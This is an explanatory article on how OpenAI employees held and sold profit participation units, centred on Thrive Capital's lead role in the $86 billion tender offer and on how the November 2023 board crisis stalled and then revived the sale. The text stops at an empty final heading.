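# Thrive Capital and the 2023–2024 sale of OpenAI employee shares

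## What OpenAI employees owned and how they could sell it

OpenAI is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. In autumn 2023, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital agreed to lead a purchase of equity from OpenAI's employees. The price valued the company at about $86 billion, as Fortune (2023) reported during the talks. The money would go to the employees, not OpenAI. That November, the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within days, and the sale closed in early 2024.

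OpenAI employees held claims on the future profits of a company that a nonprofit controlled. The press usually called these claims "shares", though they were not ordinary stock. In practice, employees could turn them into money only when OpenAI organised a sale.

### A company under a nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) called the new arm a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment.

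The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm and could dismiss its chief executive. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake at a time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI counted decisions about payouts among these. These rules meant that the directors who voted on such decisions would not gain financially from a higher price for the employees' equity.

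By 2023 the single partnership had become several layers of companies. According to Domdomegg's *OpenAI corporate structure*, a chart drawn mostly from later court filings, employees held their units in Aestas Management Company, which owned Aestas LLC. Aestas LLC had a stake in OpenAI Holdings, and further down was OpenAI Global, the capped-profit company in which Microsoft also had an interest. Any profit had to pass through all of these companies before it reached an employee.

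Employees who wanted to sell depended on OpenAI GP LLC, the manager of Aestas. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, and Altman signed for it as chief executive. The power to arrange a sale of employees' units therefore rested ultimately with the nonprofit's board, which could also fire Altman. In its 2023 tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the nonprofit described itself as "the governing body for all of OpenAI". The arrangement lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, moved all equity holders to one type of conventional stock.

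### Profit participation units

Employees held their equity as profit participation units, which The Information, a technology news site, described as "essentially, rights to future OpenAI profits". Former employees said that with every grant they had to send the US tax authority a form stating that its fair market value at the time of the grant was $0, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars*, from June 2024. That value is plausible because the units were a share only in future profits.

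The terms appear in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April. Vox later published the document, as Business Insider reported. Employees held their units in a company one layer above Aestas LLC, but the agreement's clauses on vesting and transfer also applied to individual holders. It opens with a warning that the company "may never make a profit" and is free to reinvest all its cash without owing the holders anything.

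Units vested over four years, with a quarter vesting on the first anniversary of the grant and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. An employee granted 4,800 units would have 1,200 vested units after one year and gain another 100 each month. OpenAI could agree on a different schedule with any individual. It could also require people who left to withdraw as members, in which case their unvested units lapsed. It had considerably broader powers over former employees' vested units, and these became a source of conflict in 2024.

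The limit on how much an employee's unit could grow in value is not firmly established. In 2019 OpenAI said that it negotiated the cap in advance with each holder, including employees, but the only figure it gave was the 100-fold limit for first-round investors. A forum note, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects the later evidence. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors, and press reports in 2023 said it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. According to the note, it is unclear how any of this worked for employees. An investor's cap is a multiple of the sum invested, but employees who received units as pay had not invested any money for them, so their cap must have been calculated from something else.

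### Why a holder could not simply sell

A holder of OpenAI units could not transfer any part of a unit without the company's consent, whereas an employee of a listed company can usually sell vested stock on any trading day. Even with consent, the seller had to supply a lawyer's opinion, or enough information for OpenAI's lawyers to form their own, and pay the company's legal costs.

Some of the restrictions had ordinary legal reasons. The agreement barred any transfer that would leave the company with more than 2,000 holders of record, a threshold at which US securities law can require a private company to report publicly. It also barred transfers that would make the company a "publicly traded partnership", which US law generally taxes as a corporation. Transfers that broke these rules were void. Private companies commonly restrict the resale of their stock, so requiring consent was not unusual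 in itself.

OpenAI's employees had few other ways to get cash, however, because the company had no stock market listing in prospect and no duty to distribute profits. That left the tender offer, an offer to buy existing units from many holders at one price within a set period. Under the OpenAI agreement, fully vested units "may be eligible" for such a sale, but vesting gave employees no right to sell. The manager decided who could sell, who could buy, how many units could be sold, when, and at what price.

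Later tenders also required a two-year hold. In the late 2024 tender, sellers had to have received their units more than two years earlier, according to Fortune (2024). NBC Boston added that they also had to have held them for at least two years. For a 2025 sale, Fortune (2025) instead described the condition as at least two years at the company.

Whether the two-year hold already applied in 2023 is unconfirmed. The April 2023 agreement does not mention it in the clauses on vesting, transfers or tender offers, but the manager could have added it to the terms of any single offer. If the manager did so in autumn 2023, nobody who joined after autumn 2021 could have sold anything. Even without the hold, the standard vesting schedule would have prevented anyone whose first grant was less than a year old from selling.

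### How a tender offer works

A tender offer begins when the company, or an investor who approaches it, finds a lead investor, who negotiates the price and terms and usually buys the most shares. Other buyers may join on the same terms. This stage has no fixed length. OpenAI's second tender took from the autumn of 2022 to the following spring, alongside talks over a large investment by Microsoft.

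The holders then receive the offer documents, which give the price, deadline, conditions and information about the business. These documents could give OpenAI's staff a rare view of the company's finances. In an internal document that CNBC obtained, OpenAI wrote that it had disclosed "detailed financial data" in earlier tenders, along with unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. It said the law required it to share certain information with all buyers and sellers in the same offer.

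During the election period, each holder decides whether to sell and how many units, up to a per-person sales limit. The closing follows the deadline, and the units change hands and the buyers pay then. The buyer of an OpenAI unit had to take on the seller's obligations under the agreement, and the unit kept its economic terms unless the company consented to a change. An outside investor who bought from an employee therefore acquired the same right to profits that might never come, in a company that put its mission first.

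Rule 14e-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, requires a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days from the day it first goes out to holders. The same minimum appears in an archived copy from 2009 and in FindLaw's text current as of January 2025, so there is little doubt that it applied in 2023. According to CertFuel, a study site for securities exams, if the buyer changes the price or the share of the company it wants, the offer must stay open for at least 10 more business days after notice of the change. Once the offer ends, the buyer must promptly pay for the securities or return them. The SEC presented these requirements in 1979 as protection against fraud and manipulation, and the waiting periods give holders time to read and think before they commit.

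Rule 14e-1 applies to private companies as well as listed ones. Debevoise's *SEC Exemptive Order Reduces Minimum Tender Offer Period* (2026), a law firm's briefing, places a private company's offer for its own equity under Regulation 14E, which includes Rule 14e-1. In April 2026 SEC staff cut the minimum offer period to 10 business days for private companies buying back their own securities, subject to conditions, but Goodwin's *SEC Shortens Minimum Tender Offer Period* (2026) notes that offers by outside buyers for private companies do not qualify.

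The rule does not cover the period before the offer goes out. The buyers and the company can spend months negotiating a price, and employees may come to count on the money before anyone is obliged to pay them.

### What a valuation means

In a funding round, the company creates new shares or units and receives the money from their sale. In January 2023, for example, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft planned to invest up to $10 billion in OpenAI, possibly with part of it in services instead of cash. In a tender offer, an investor buys existing units from employees, and the company receives nothing for them. The company benefits indirectly because it can keep staff who might otherwise leave for an employer whose stock they could sell.

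Reporters confused OpenAI's spring 2023 employee share sale with new investment in the company. Babu's Reuters report, *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation*, corrected an earlier version that had put the sale at $10 billion or more, but the corrected headline still called it a funding round. TechCrunch's *OpenAI closes $300M share sale at $27B-29B valuation*, on which the Reuters story was based, included an update explaining that the tender money was separate from Microsoft's.

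Both kinds of deal produce a valuation, the worth of the whole company that the price of one unit implies. The sum is simple:

valuation = price of one unit × total number of units and equivalent claims

OpenAI's tender of late 2024 priced units at $210 each, in line with a funding round that had valued the company at $157 billion. Dividing the valuation by the price gives about 750 million units. SoftBank, the Japanese group that was buying, planned to spend up to $1.6 billion, enough for some 7.6 million units, or about 1% of the total. The valuation comes from applying the price a few buyers accepted for a small part of the company to all of it, and nobody had offered to pay $157 billion for the whole. The estimate was especially rough for OpenAI because holders had negotiated different caps, so their claims were not strictly alike.

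### The tenders of 2021 and spring 2023

OpenAI held its first tender in mid-2021, at a valuation of $14 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, the startup behind ChatGPT, discusses tender offer* (2023). Little else about the tender is public.

Preparations for the second sale began in autumn 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI in Talks for $29 Billion Value, WSJ Says* (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that by early January 2023 Thrive Capital and another venture firm, Founders Fund, were discussing buying at least $300 million of shares at a valuation of about $29 billion. That was roughly double the 2021 valuation, and OpenAI had little revenue.

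CNBC dates the tender to between April and June 2023. The buyers paid just over $300 million. TechCrunch, which had seen documents, named Tiger Global, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive and K2 Global as buyers, and a source added Founders Fund. TechCrunch gave the valuation as $27 billion to $29 billion, while The Information put it at roughly $27 billion. At either valuation, the buyers acquired about 1% of the company.

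OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time. An even split of the $300 million would have given each of them about $750,000, but the real distribution must have been far more uneven, since only some employees sold and former employees could also take part. By October, buyers were discussing a price around three times what those sellers had received, at a valuation of $86 billion.

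## Thrive's agreement to lead the sale, autumn 2023

Thrive Capital, the lead investor in the sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, is a New York venture firm that Joshua Kushner started in 2010. Its first fund was $5 million, and by 2023 its eighth was $3.3 billion. Kushner had known Altman since about 2011. *The rise of Joshua Kushner* (Shontell, 2023), a Fortune profile, describes a firm that made only a few large deals a year and increasingly used tender offers to build big stakes in the companies it favoured.

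Thrive's first investment in OpenAI grew out of a conversation in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. At an event for technology executives in Arizona, Altman cautioned Kushner that Microsoft already had a large stake and that competitors might copy any technical lead and wipe out the profits, but Kushner still wanted to invest. According to *The New World*, Stern's (2025) profile of Kushner in the magazine Colossus, Thrive sent OpenAI a term sheet that spring, offering to invest $130 million from its main fund at a $29 billion valuation. No other investor submitted a term sheet.

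Shontell gives nearly the same sum, just under $130 million, but dates the investment to early 2023. Thrive may have made its offer in 2022 and paid the following year. Stern also mentions a $150 million check at the same valuation, and the extra $20 million could have come from outside the main fund. OpenAI's revenue when Thrive invested was about $50 million a year.

Thrive had already used tender offers at GitHub, which hosts software code, and at Stripe, a payments company. It built a stake of about 10% in GitHub before Microsoft bought the company for $7.5 billion. It bought part of that stake at a 25% discount after GitHub had lost three senior executives and other investors had grown nervous. In early 2023 Stripe needed several billion dollars, largely because its earliest employees' stock awards were about to expire and leave them with a huge tax bill. Thrive invested $1.8 billion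 at about half of Stripe's previous valuation and helped raise the rest. OpenAI's units came with no such discount that autumn, and Thrive would be paying about three times the spring price.

### From the first talks to $86 billion

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 26 September 2023 that OpenAI had begun pitching investors on a sale of existing shares at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's summary, *OpenAI reportedly exploring share sale on an up to $90B valuation* (2023). The company told investors it expected $1 billion of revenue that year and many billions in 2024.

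On 19 October, Bloomberg's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares* (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, 2023) narrowed the reported valuation to $86 billion. It cautioned that OpenAI had not settled how much each buyer would get and that the terms could still change. The Financial Times reported the same valuation that day and named Thrive as a participant. By 23 October, The Information had reported that Thrive would lead the purchase, according to *OpenAI Approaches $80B Valuation With New Deal* (Bowden, 2023). The Information's valuation of "at least $80 billion" is compatible with $86 billion. Shontell also dates Thrive's agreement to October.

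Stern, writing two years later, dates the commitment earlier. Stern writes that Thrive was working on a deal at about $90 billion by the summer of 2023 and agreed in August to buy $400 million of a $500 million tender offer. The two accounts may describe different steps. Thrive could have promised a sum in August, OpenAI could have used that promise to attract other buyers in September, and the parties could have set the price in October. This sequence is a guess, though it would fit how tender offers usually come together. Stern had unusual access to Thrive's partners but gives no source for the August date. The reporters of autumn 2023 relied on unnamed people close to the talks.

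OpenAI wanted the sale mainly for hiring. A person familiar with the company's thinking told the Financial Times that letting staff sell shares would help it compete with start-ups and established companies such as Google and Amazon for engineers. In an undated anecdote in Stern's profile, Altman recalls a candidate who had heard from a rival employer that investors would not support more OpenAI tenders. Altman texted Kushner at 2 a.m. New York time, and Kushner spent 90 minutes on the phone with the candidate, who joined OpenAI.

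Altman had little to gain directly from a higher price. The Financial Times reported that Altman had said he held no direct stake in OpenAI, only an "immaterial" one through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

### How much was for sale, and to whom

Reports of the offer's size range from $500 million to more than $1 billion. In September, *OpenAI's skyrocketing valuation could reach $90 billion*, in The Decoder, repeated the Journal's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars. In October, the Financial Times reported a maximum of $1 billion, but its sources expected the total to be considerably lower because many employees would keep their stock. In late November, The Information wrote that the buyers would buy up to $1 billion of shares, "and conceivably more", from employees or other investors. Stern's figure is $500 million.

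Some of this disagreement probably comes from reporters measuring different things. Buyers may have been willing to purchase up to $1 billion of units, while OpenAI may have first planned for, or expected holders to sell, $500 million. At an $86 billion valuation, those amounts are about 1.2% and 0.6% of the company.

The known commitments suggest that the offer had grown beyond $500 million by November. The Information reported that Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm and already an OpenAI shareholder, had committed about $100 million before Altman's dismissal. Stern attributes another $400 million to Thrive, so the two commitments alone would have filled a $500 million offer. But The Information expected "a range of investors" to take part, so either the offer was larger or some buyers would have had to accept less than they had asked for.

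Thrive's share of the purchase is also uncertain. A $400 million purchase would be 80% of a $500 million offer but 40% of a $1 billion one. Stern writes that Thrive had committed around $700 million in total to OpenAI by 17 November. The first investment and the $400 million add up to $530 million or $550 million, which leaves at least $150 million unexplained. Thrive had bought units in the spring 2023 tender, which may account for some of the difference. It may also have increased its part of the autumn purchase after August.

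Accounts conflict on whether two other early backers, Sequoia Capital and Khosla Ventures, were buying. Nover's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale* named both firms and Thrive as leaders of the investor group. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that neither was taking part. The Decoder's account is more convincing because it rests on specific reporting about who had declined, and because both firms already owned part of OpenAI and could easily have been mistaken for buyers. The Decoder added that OpenAI's structure had made some investors wary, though many other venture firms were happy to buy.

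### Whether the price made sense

The Information calculated that the new valuation was more than 60 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent period, often one month, projected over a full year. McKay's *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Tender Offer* put annualised revenue at an estimated $1.3 billion, or about $108 million a month. The multiple was about 62 at a valuation of $80 billion and 66 at the $86 billion price. The $86 billion price was 86 times the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to take in during 2023.

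Tan and colleagues pointed out that the valuation would have put OpenAI behind only SpaceX and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, among private companies, and ahead of Stripe and the online retailer Shein.

But OpenAI's revenue had grown much faster than its valuation. When Thrive first invested, the company was valued at $29 billion, 580 times its annual revenue of about $50 million. By autumn the valuation had roughly tripled, while annualised revenue had grown 26-fold. An investor who had thought $29 billion reasonable could argue that $86 billion was a better price relative to sales. Thrive was also tracking OpenAI's usage and revenue with its own data tools, and Shontell writes that the growth it saw gave the firm confidence to invest.

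The argument is weaker for profits, which unit holders had a claim on. OpenAI did not expect to make a profit in the near term because training and running large models cost so much, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI in talks to sell employee shares at $86 billion valuation*. Revenue could therefore stay high for years without holders receiving any payment. A buyer at the $86 billion valuation was betting that profits would eventually be enormous, or that somebody else would later pay more for the units.

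Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, defended the price in the Financial Times. The paper noted that venture capitalists would not normally pay such a multiple, and Khosla replied that OpenAI's "stunning" technical progress and revenue growth could quickly change the calculation. His firm had backed OpenAI in 2018 and stood to gain from a high valuation, but if The Decoder is right, it chose not to buy shares at this price.

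### What the buyers were risking

The buyers would have been in a poor position if OpenAI had failed, because tender offers can leave a buyer with low priority for payment, as Shontell explains. A failed company pays its lenders first. Investors who bought new stock in a funding round have often negotiated the right to recover their money next, and ordinary holders, including employees, share whatever remains. Someone who buys from an employee usually takes the employee's place in that order, even after paying a price that assumes the company will do extremely well.

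OpenAI's structure added other risks. The units might never pay anything, and buying them gave Thrive no power over the nonprofit board. In 2022, Kushner's colleagues had warned him about the nonprofit structure and Microsoft's privileged position. According to Stern, Kushner answered that a company able to create so much value could solve everything else. He was judging how OpenAI's people would behave under pressure, since Thrive had no contractual means of removing the board.

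A $400 million purchase was also large for Thrive, at about 12% of its $3.3 billion eighth fund. The firm may, however, have spread the cost over several funds or brought in outside investors, as it had for Stripe. In 2015 it put 7% of a fund into GitHub, and its own investors called to ask whether the money was lost.

Thrive's stake has since risen sharply in value on paper. Stern put OpenAI's valuation at $500 billion in October 2025, almost six times the valuation in the tender, before allowing for dilution. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter* (2026) reported that Thrive was selling part of its OpenAI stake but had turned almost none of the gains in the fund built on OpenAI and SpaceX into cash. None of this could have been known in autumn 2023, and the later valuations are poor evidence of how risky the purchase was at the time.

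### What $86 billion meant to one employee

For employees, the new price could turn a comfortable sum into a fortune. Take an illustrative holder whose units were worth $3 million at the $27 billion valuation of the spring tender. If the number of units in the company had stayed the same, their value would have risen in proportion to the valuation:

$3 million × (86 ÷ 27) ≈ $9.6 million

The holder would have gained about $6.6 million in roughly six months without receiving any new units. Dilution would have made the actual gain somewhat smaller, because companies keep issuing equity to new staff and investors, which divides the valuation among more units. With 10% more units, for example, the same holding would have been worth about $8.7 million.

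The higher figure was an estimate until a buyer paid it, so our illustrative holder could not yet spend the $9.6 million. Even in a successful tender, the holder might not have been able to sell everything, because units had to be vested and the offer could limit sales. Some holders would also have preferred to wait. Anyone who sold in the spring had missed a threefold rise, which helps explain why the Financial Times's sources expected many employees to keep their stock.

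By mid-November the tender was in its final stages, and a person familiar with it told The Information that it could close as soon as December. At least three former employees were planning to sell. The tender had a price but had not closed when the board dismissed Altman on 17 November.

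## The board crisis and the stalled sale, November 2023

OpenAI's employees were partway through the tender offer when the board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. The following Monday, Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December and that the money had not yet been wired. If Shontell had the deadline right, the 20-business-day minimum means holders received the offer by about the first week of November. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the investors were still planning to make an offer, so the formal documents may not have gone out.

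### From Friday to Wednesday

The board's only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Private trading in OpenAI stock stopped the same day. A week earlier, sellers were offering blocks of shares at prices that valued the company at more than $100 billion. According to the South China Morning Post, the news left deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars pending.

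By Saturday, three former employees who planned to sell had told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower valuation if it did. That night The Information updated its article to report that the tender "appeared safe", because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. The outlook had improved because Altman's return seemed more likely, not because OpenAI's products or revenue had changed. It continued to depend on the odds of his return for the rest of the crisis.

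Those odds fell sharply on Sunday. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and interim chief executive, told a director that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring both men to run a new AI unit.

Late on Monday morning, Shontell judged the sale "as good as dead without Altman back at OpenAI". About two hours later, Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, called it "effectively dead on arrival". But Shontell did not report that any buyer had withdrawn, and the South China Morning Post's source said Thrive was still going ahead. A second tender, planned for early 2024 to let early investors sell, was also in doubt.

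After Altman was reinstated late on Tuesday night, The Information reported that the employee sale was back on track at the same $86 billion valuation and should close in December. The publication could not establish whether Sound Ventures would still invest the $100 million it had promised.

The unchanged price is a little surprising, because the board had just shown that it could remove the chief executive without consulting investors, a risk that had previously been theoretical for buyers. Thrive had also bought into GitHub at a discount after a management crisis there. It may have decided that a lower price for OpenAI shares was not worth a dispute with the staff who had just fought for Altman's return, but neither Thrive nor OpenAI has publicly explained the decision.

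### What Thrive did

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, phoned Joshua Kushner within an hour of learning about the dismissal. Lightcap told Shontell, for the profile of Kushner, that he had expected a panicked investor, but Kushner asked how he was and what Thrive could do to help. The two spoke around the clock for the next five days, and Lightcap came to confide in Kushner while he tried to keep the staff calm.

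Kushner told Stern that in response, "we just immediately went to war." Thrive's partners kept a video call running for five days. Altman recalled that Kushner did not leave his hotel room for 72 hours.

Stern also describes a campaign against the board in which Thrive used its connections at Microsoft, pressured other investors, shaped press coverage and prepared class action lawsuits. Stern hedges these claims with "reportedly" and "it seems", and says the account comes mainly from open sources because Kushner refused to discuss specifics and others were reluctant to.

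Reports from the time support part of it. Investors led by Thrive were trying to arrange Altman's return, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which drew on reporting from the Financial Times and Bloomberg. Venture investors were also exploring legal action, though the article did not name Thrive among them. Beltran (2023), in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*, reported on Tuesday that some firms were still considering a lawsuit. Others considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, which seemed designed to pressure the board, according to the South China Morning Post.

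Stern probably overstates how alone Thrive was. The profile calls Thrive the only significant outside investor with an incentive to want Altman back, but the South China Morning Post also named Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global as part of the effort to reinstate him. As Shontell understood it, one of the venture firms had helped draft the staff's letter to the board. Shontell's Monday article does not name the firm, and nothing else in the reporting links Thrive to the drafting.

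Most of the people who praised Thrive's conduct had something to gain. Lightcap and Altman were counting on its money, and Kushner had hundreds of millions of dollars at risk. Shontell's profile first appeared on 2 December 2023, before the sale had closed. By the time Altman spoke to Stern in 2025, Thrive had invested another $1 billion. Stern also reports that Thrive concluded the board's accusations against Altman were baseless. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the detailed complaints that OpenAI executives later confirmed under oath.

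An anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that Thrive was pressing ahead "assuming it can lure Altman back to OpenAI", and the newspaper added that the plans could be in jeopardy if he did not return. This is the closest thing to a reported condition, but it is not a stated refusal to buy. Neither Shontell nor Stern reports that Thrive told the board or the staff it would buy only if Altman came back. The offer documents would show when the buyers could withdraw, but they are not public.

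Thrive may not have needed to state a condition. Stern sees the tender as Thrive's main leverage over the board, because employees who had waited years to sell might revolt if they lost the chance. By Monday anyone at OpenAI could guess that investors would not buy shares at an $86 billion valuation if Altman and most of the staff were gone, and Fortune was reporting the same.

### The letter and Microsoft's job offer

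On Monday the staff demanded in a letter that every director resign and that the company reinstate Altman and Brockman. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which they said had "assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees". More than 500 people had signed by late morning, and The Irish Times put the total at 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day. The signers included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors behind the dismissal.

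Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Musk v. Altman in 2026 that the company had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the firing, according to The American Bazaar. In that case, Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal.

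Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us". California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* reported that, in her view, the offer made the staff's threat to leave together much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Without the offer, 747 people would have had to find new employers individually, and the board could have hoped to keep many of them. A source told The Irish Times that the board was prepared to test their willingness to quit.

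### How much money was at stake

In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, explains the staff's support by saying that "they all have an interest in the for-profit". She points out that OpenAI had moved the original nonprofit's employees into the for-profit company, which left few people to stand up for the nonprofit. Her argument shows that the staff had an incentive, but not how much it influenced them.

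Business Insider interviewed current and former OpenAI staff in December 2023, and Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* includes their comments. One employee thought Altman was not the best chief executive, but said that millions of dollars and equity were at stake. Some had felt pressure to sign. A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff, and a current one said nobody wanted to work there because it was the slowest of the big companies.

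Microsoft's promise to match OpenAI employees' pay was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would compensate people for their lost units. According to Sohail, base salaries typically started at $300,000, and equity packages were typically worth $2 million over four years. The interviews are the most direct evidence that money mattered, although a few anonymous people cannot represent all 747 signers.

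The cash on offer in the tender was much smaller than the value of everything the employees held. The highest firm figure for the sale was $1 billion. Lightcap, however, told Altman and Nadella during the crisis that paying employees for all their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units included, according to a report in The Information that Siegler quotes. Nadella gave a similar estimate in court, nearly $25 billion, for hiring Altman and many of the staff on matching pay and equity. Spread evenly over 770 employees, the two sums would be:

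cash in the tender: $1 billion ÷ 770 ≈ $1.3 million each

all units except Sutskever's: $25 billion ÷ 770 ≈ $32 million each

Employees did not receive equal shares, and part of the tender money would have gone to former employees or investors. Still, the whole sale came to at most 4% of the larger figure. An employee who cared only about money had much more reason to worry about OpenAI's survival than about this one chance to sell. The two were connected, because if the tender had collapsed, it would have cast doubt on the price of every unit.

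Employees had less reason to worry about their salaries than about their units. Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay of any researcher who resigned from OpenAI, and an investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. Most researchers could have found another well-paid job within days. But their units would be worth little if OpenAI fell apart, and nobody had promised in writing to make up the loss.

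### Who could have sold

OpenAI's hiring allows a rough check on the idea that employees signed the letter because of the tender. The company had about 400 employees in the spring and 770 in November, so at least 370 had joined in between. Even if all 23 employees who did not sign were recent hires, at least 347 of the signers, or 46%, had been at OpenAI for less than a year.

Under the standard schedule, none of those 347 had vested units to sell. If the two-year hold already applied, eligible sellers may have been a small minority of the signers. The spring headcount is approximate, and OpenAI could agree to faster vesting for individuals, but neither is likely to change these conclusions much.

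Recent hires also signed at about the same rate as longer-serving staff, since at least 94% of each group must have signed. If the prospect of selling shares in December had been the main motive, more recent hires would presumably have held back, although some may have signed because everyone around them was signing.

Money could still have mattered to them. A recruit who received a $2 million package at the spring price would have seen its paper value roughly triple by November, though none of it had vested. That person would have gained nothing from the December payout but a great deal if OpenAI survived for several more years.

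### Loyalty, distrust and fear of collapse

On Saturday night, before the letter existed, most of the staff, including Murati, publicly backed Altman and Brockman. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI's core team* called it "the night of a hundred hearts". Microsoft had not yet announced any jobs, and the tender looked safe only because people expected Altman to return.

Loyalty explains much less about the most senior signers. Sutskever had written the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he testified in his 2025 deposition that most of its screenshots came from Murati. She testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other. Both still signed the letter calling for his return. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial, Murati explained that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of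 falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

Sutskever similarly said that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). When a lawyer asked in the deposition whether he had been worried on the Saturday after the firing about losing his equity, he answered, "I was not concerned" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). His own lawyer stopped him from saying what the equity was worth, but Lightcap's two totals imply about $4 billion in vested units. His denial deserves some caution because so much money was at stake and because it concerns only Saturday, two days before he signed. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides.

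According to PYMNTS, the signers complained that the board had produced no evidence for its allegations, even though OpenAI's leaders had tried to accommodate the directors' concerns. Employees who held no units could also have signed for this reason. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen as chief executive, wrote that the way it had removed Altman had "seriously damaged our trust", and he promised an independent investigation.

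Fear that the company would collapse has the most support in later testimony. Sutskever recalled a meeting where executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. He remembered Toner answering that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Employees who heard about that exchange had reason to think the board might let OpenAI fail, which would wipe out their equity.

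In May 2024 Toner argued on The TED AI Show, a podcast, that the staff had faced a false choice. She said they had heard early on that either Altman would return at once, with a new board of his choosing, or OpenAI would be destroyed. She thought some of them backed his return because they were "about to make a lot of money from this upcoming tender offer". Others, she said, loved their team, feared for their jobs or cared about the work. She also said that people who had bad experiences with Altman feared he would retaliate if he kept power.

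Toner had personal reasons to see the revolt this way, since it overturned her decision and led to her losing her board seat. But she described the tender as only one of several motives, even though blaming greed alone would have suited her better. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that her fellow director Tasha McCauley testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". If those second-hand reports were accurate, the two men whom the letter sought to reinstate had caused some of the alarm.

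Employees' fear for the company is hard to distinguish from fear for their own units, because both gave them the same reason to sign. A binding promise from Microsoft to pay the full $25 billion might have made the difference visible. Employees who cared mainly about money could then have left without losing much, while those attached to OpenAI would still have wanted to save it. Microsoft had not made that promise in writing when Altman returned, so employees never faced that choice.

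## The closing in early 2024 and the rules on who could sell

Nine days after Altman's reinstatement, CNBC (2023) reported that the tender offer was going ahead at the old valuation of about $86 billion, with Thrive still leading it. Holders now had until 5 January to decide, an extra month according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023). This is consistent with the early December deadline that Shontell had reported during the crisis.

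OpenAI gave no public reason for the extension. Holders probably needed time to reconsider, because OpenAI had since lost and regained its chief executive and replaced most of its board. The price was the same, so the extension was probably not due to securities rules, which can require more time when a buyer changes the price. Thrive said only that it remained "committed" to OpenAI. Founders Fund did not take part, and Sequoia would not say whether it was buying.

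News of the closing came six weeks after the new deadline. On 16 February 2024, Metz (2024) reported a valuation of "$80 billion or more" in *OpenAI Completes Deal That Values the Company at $80 Billion*, citing three people with knowledge of the deal. Within a day, Bloomberg reported $86 billion in *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024), citing one person. The figures are compatible, and $86 billion is the better one because reporters had given it consistently since October. Bloomberg had also reported talks about new funding at a valuation of more than $100 billion, so the sellers' price may already have been low.

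CNBC, which later obtained an internal OpenAI document about past tenders, dated the whole round from November 2023 to March 2024. The weeks after mid-February may have been for former employees, whose sales typically came months after those of current staff.

### How much changed hands

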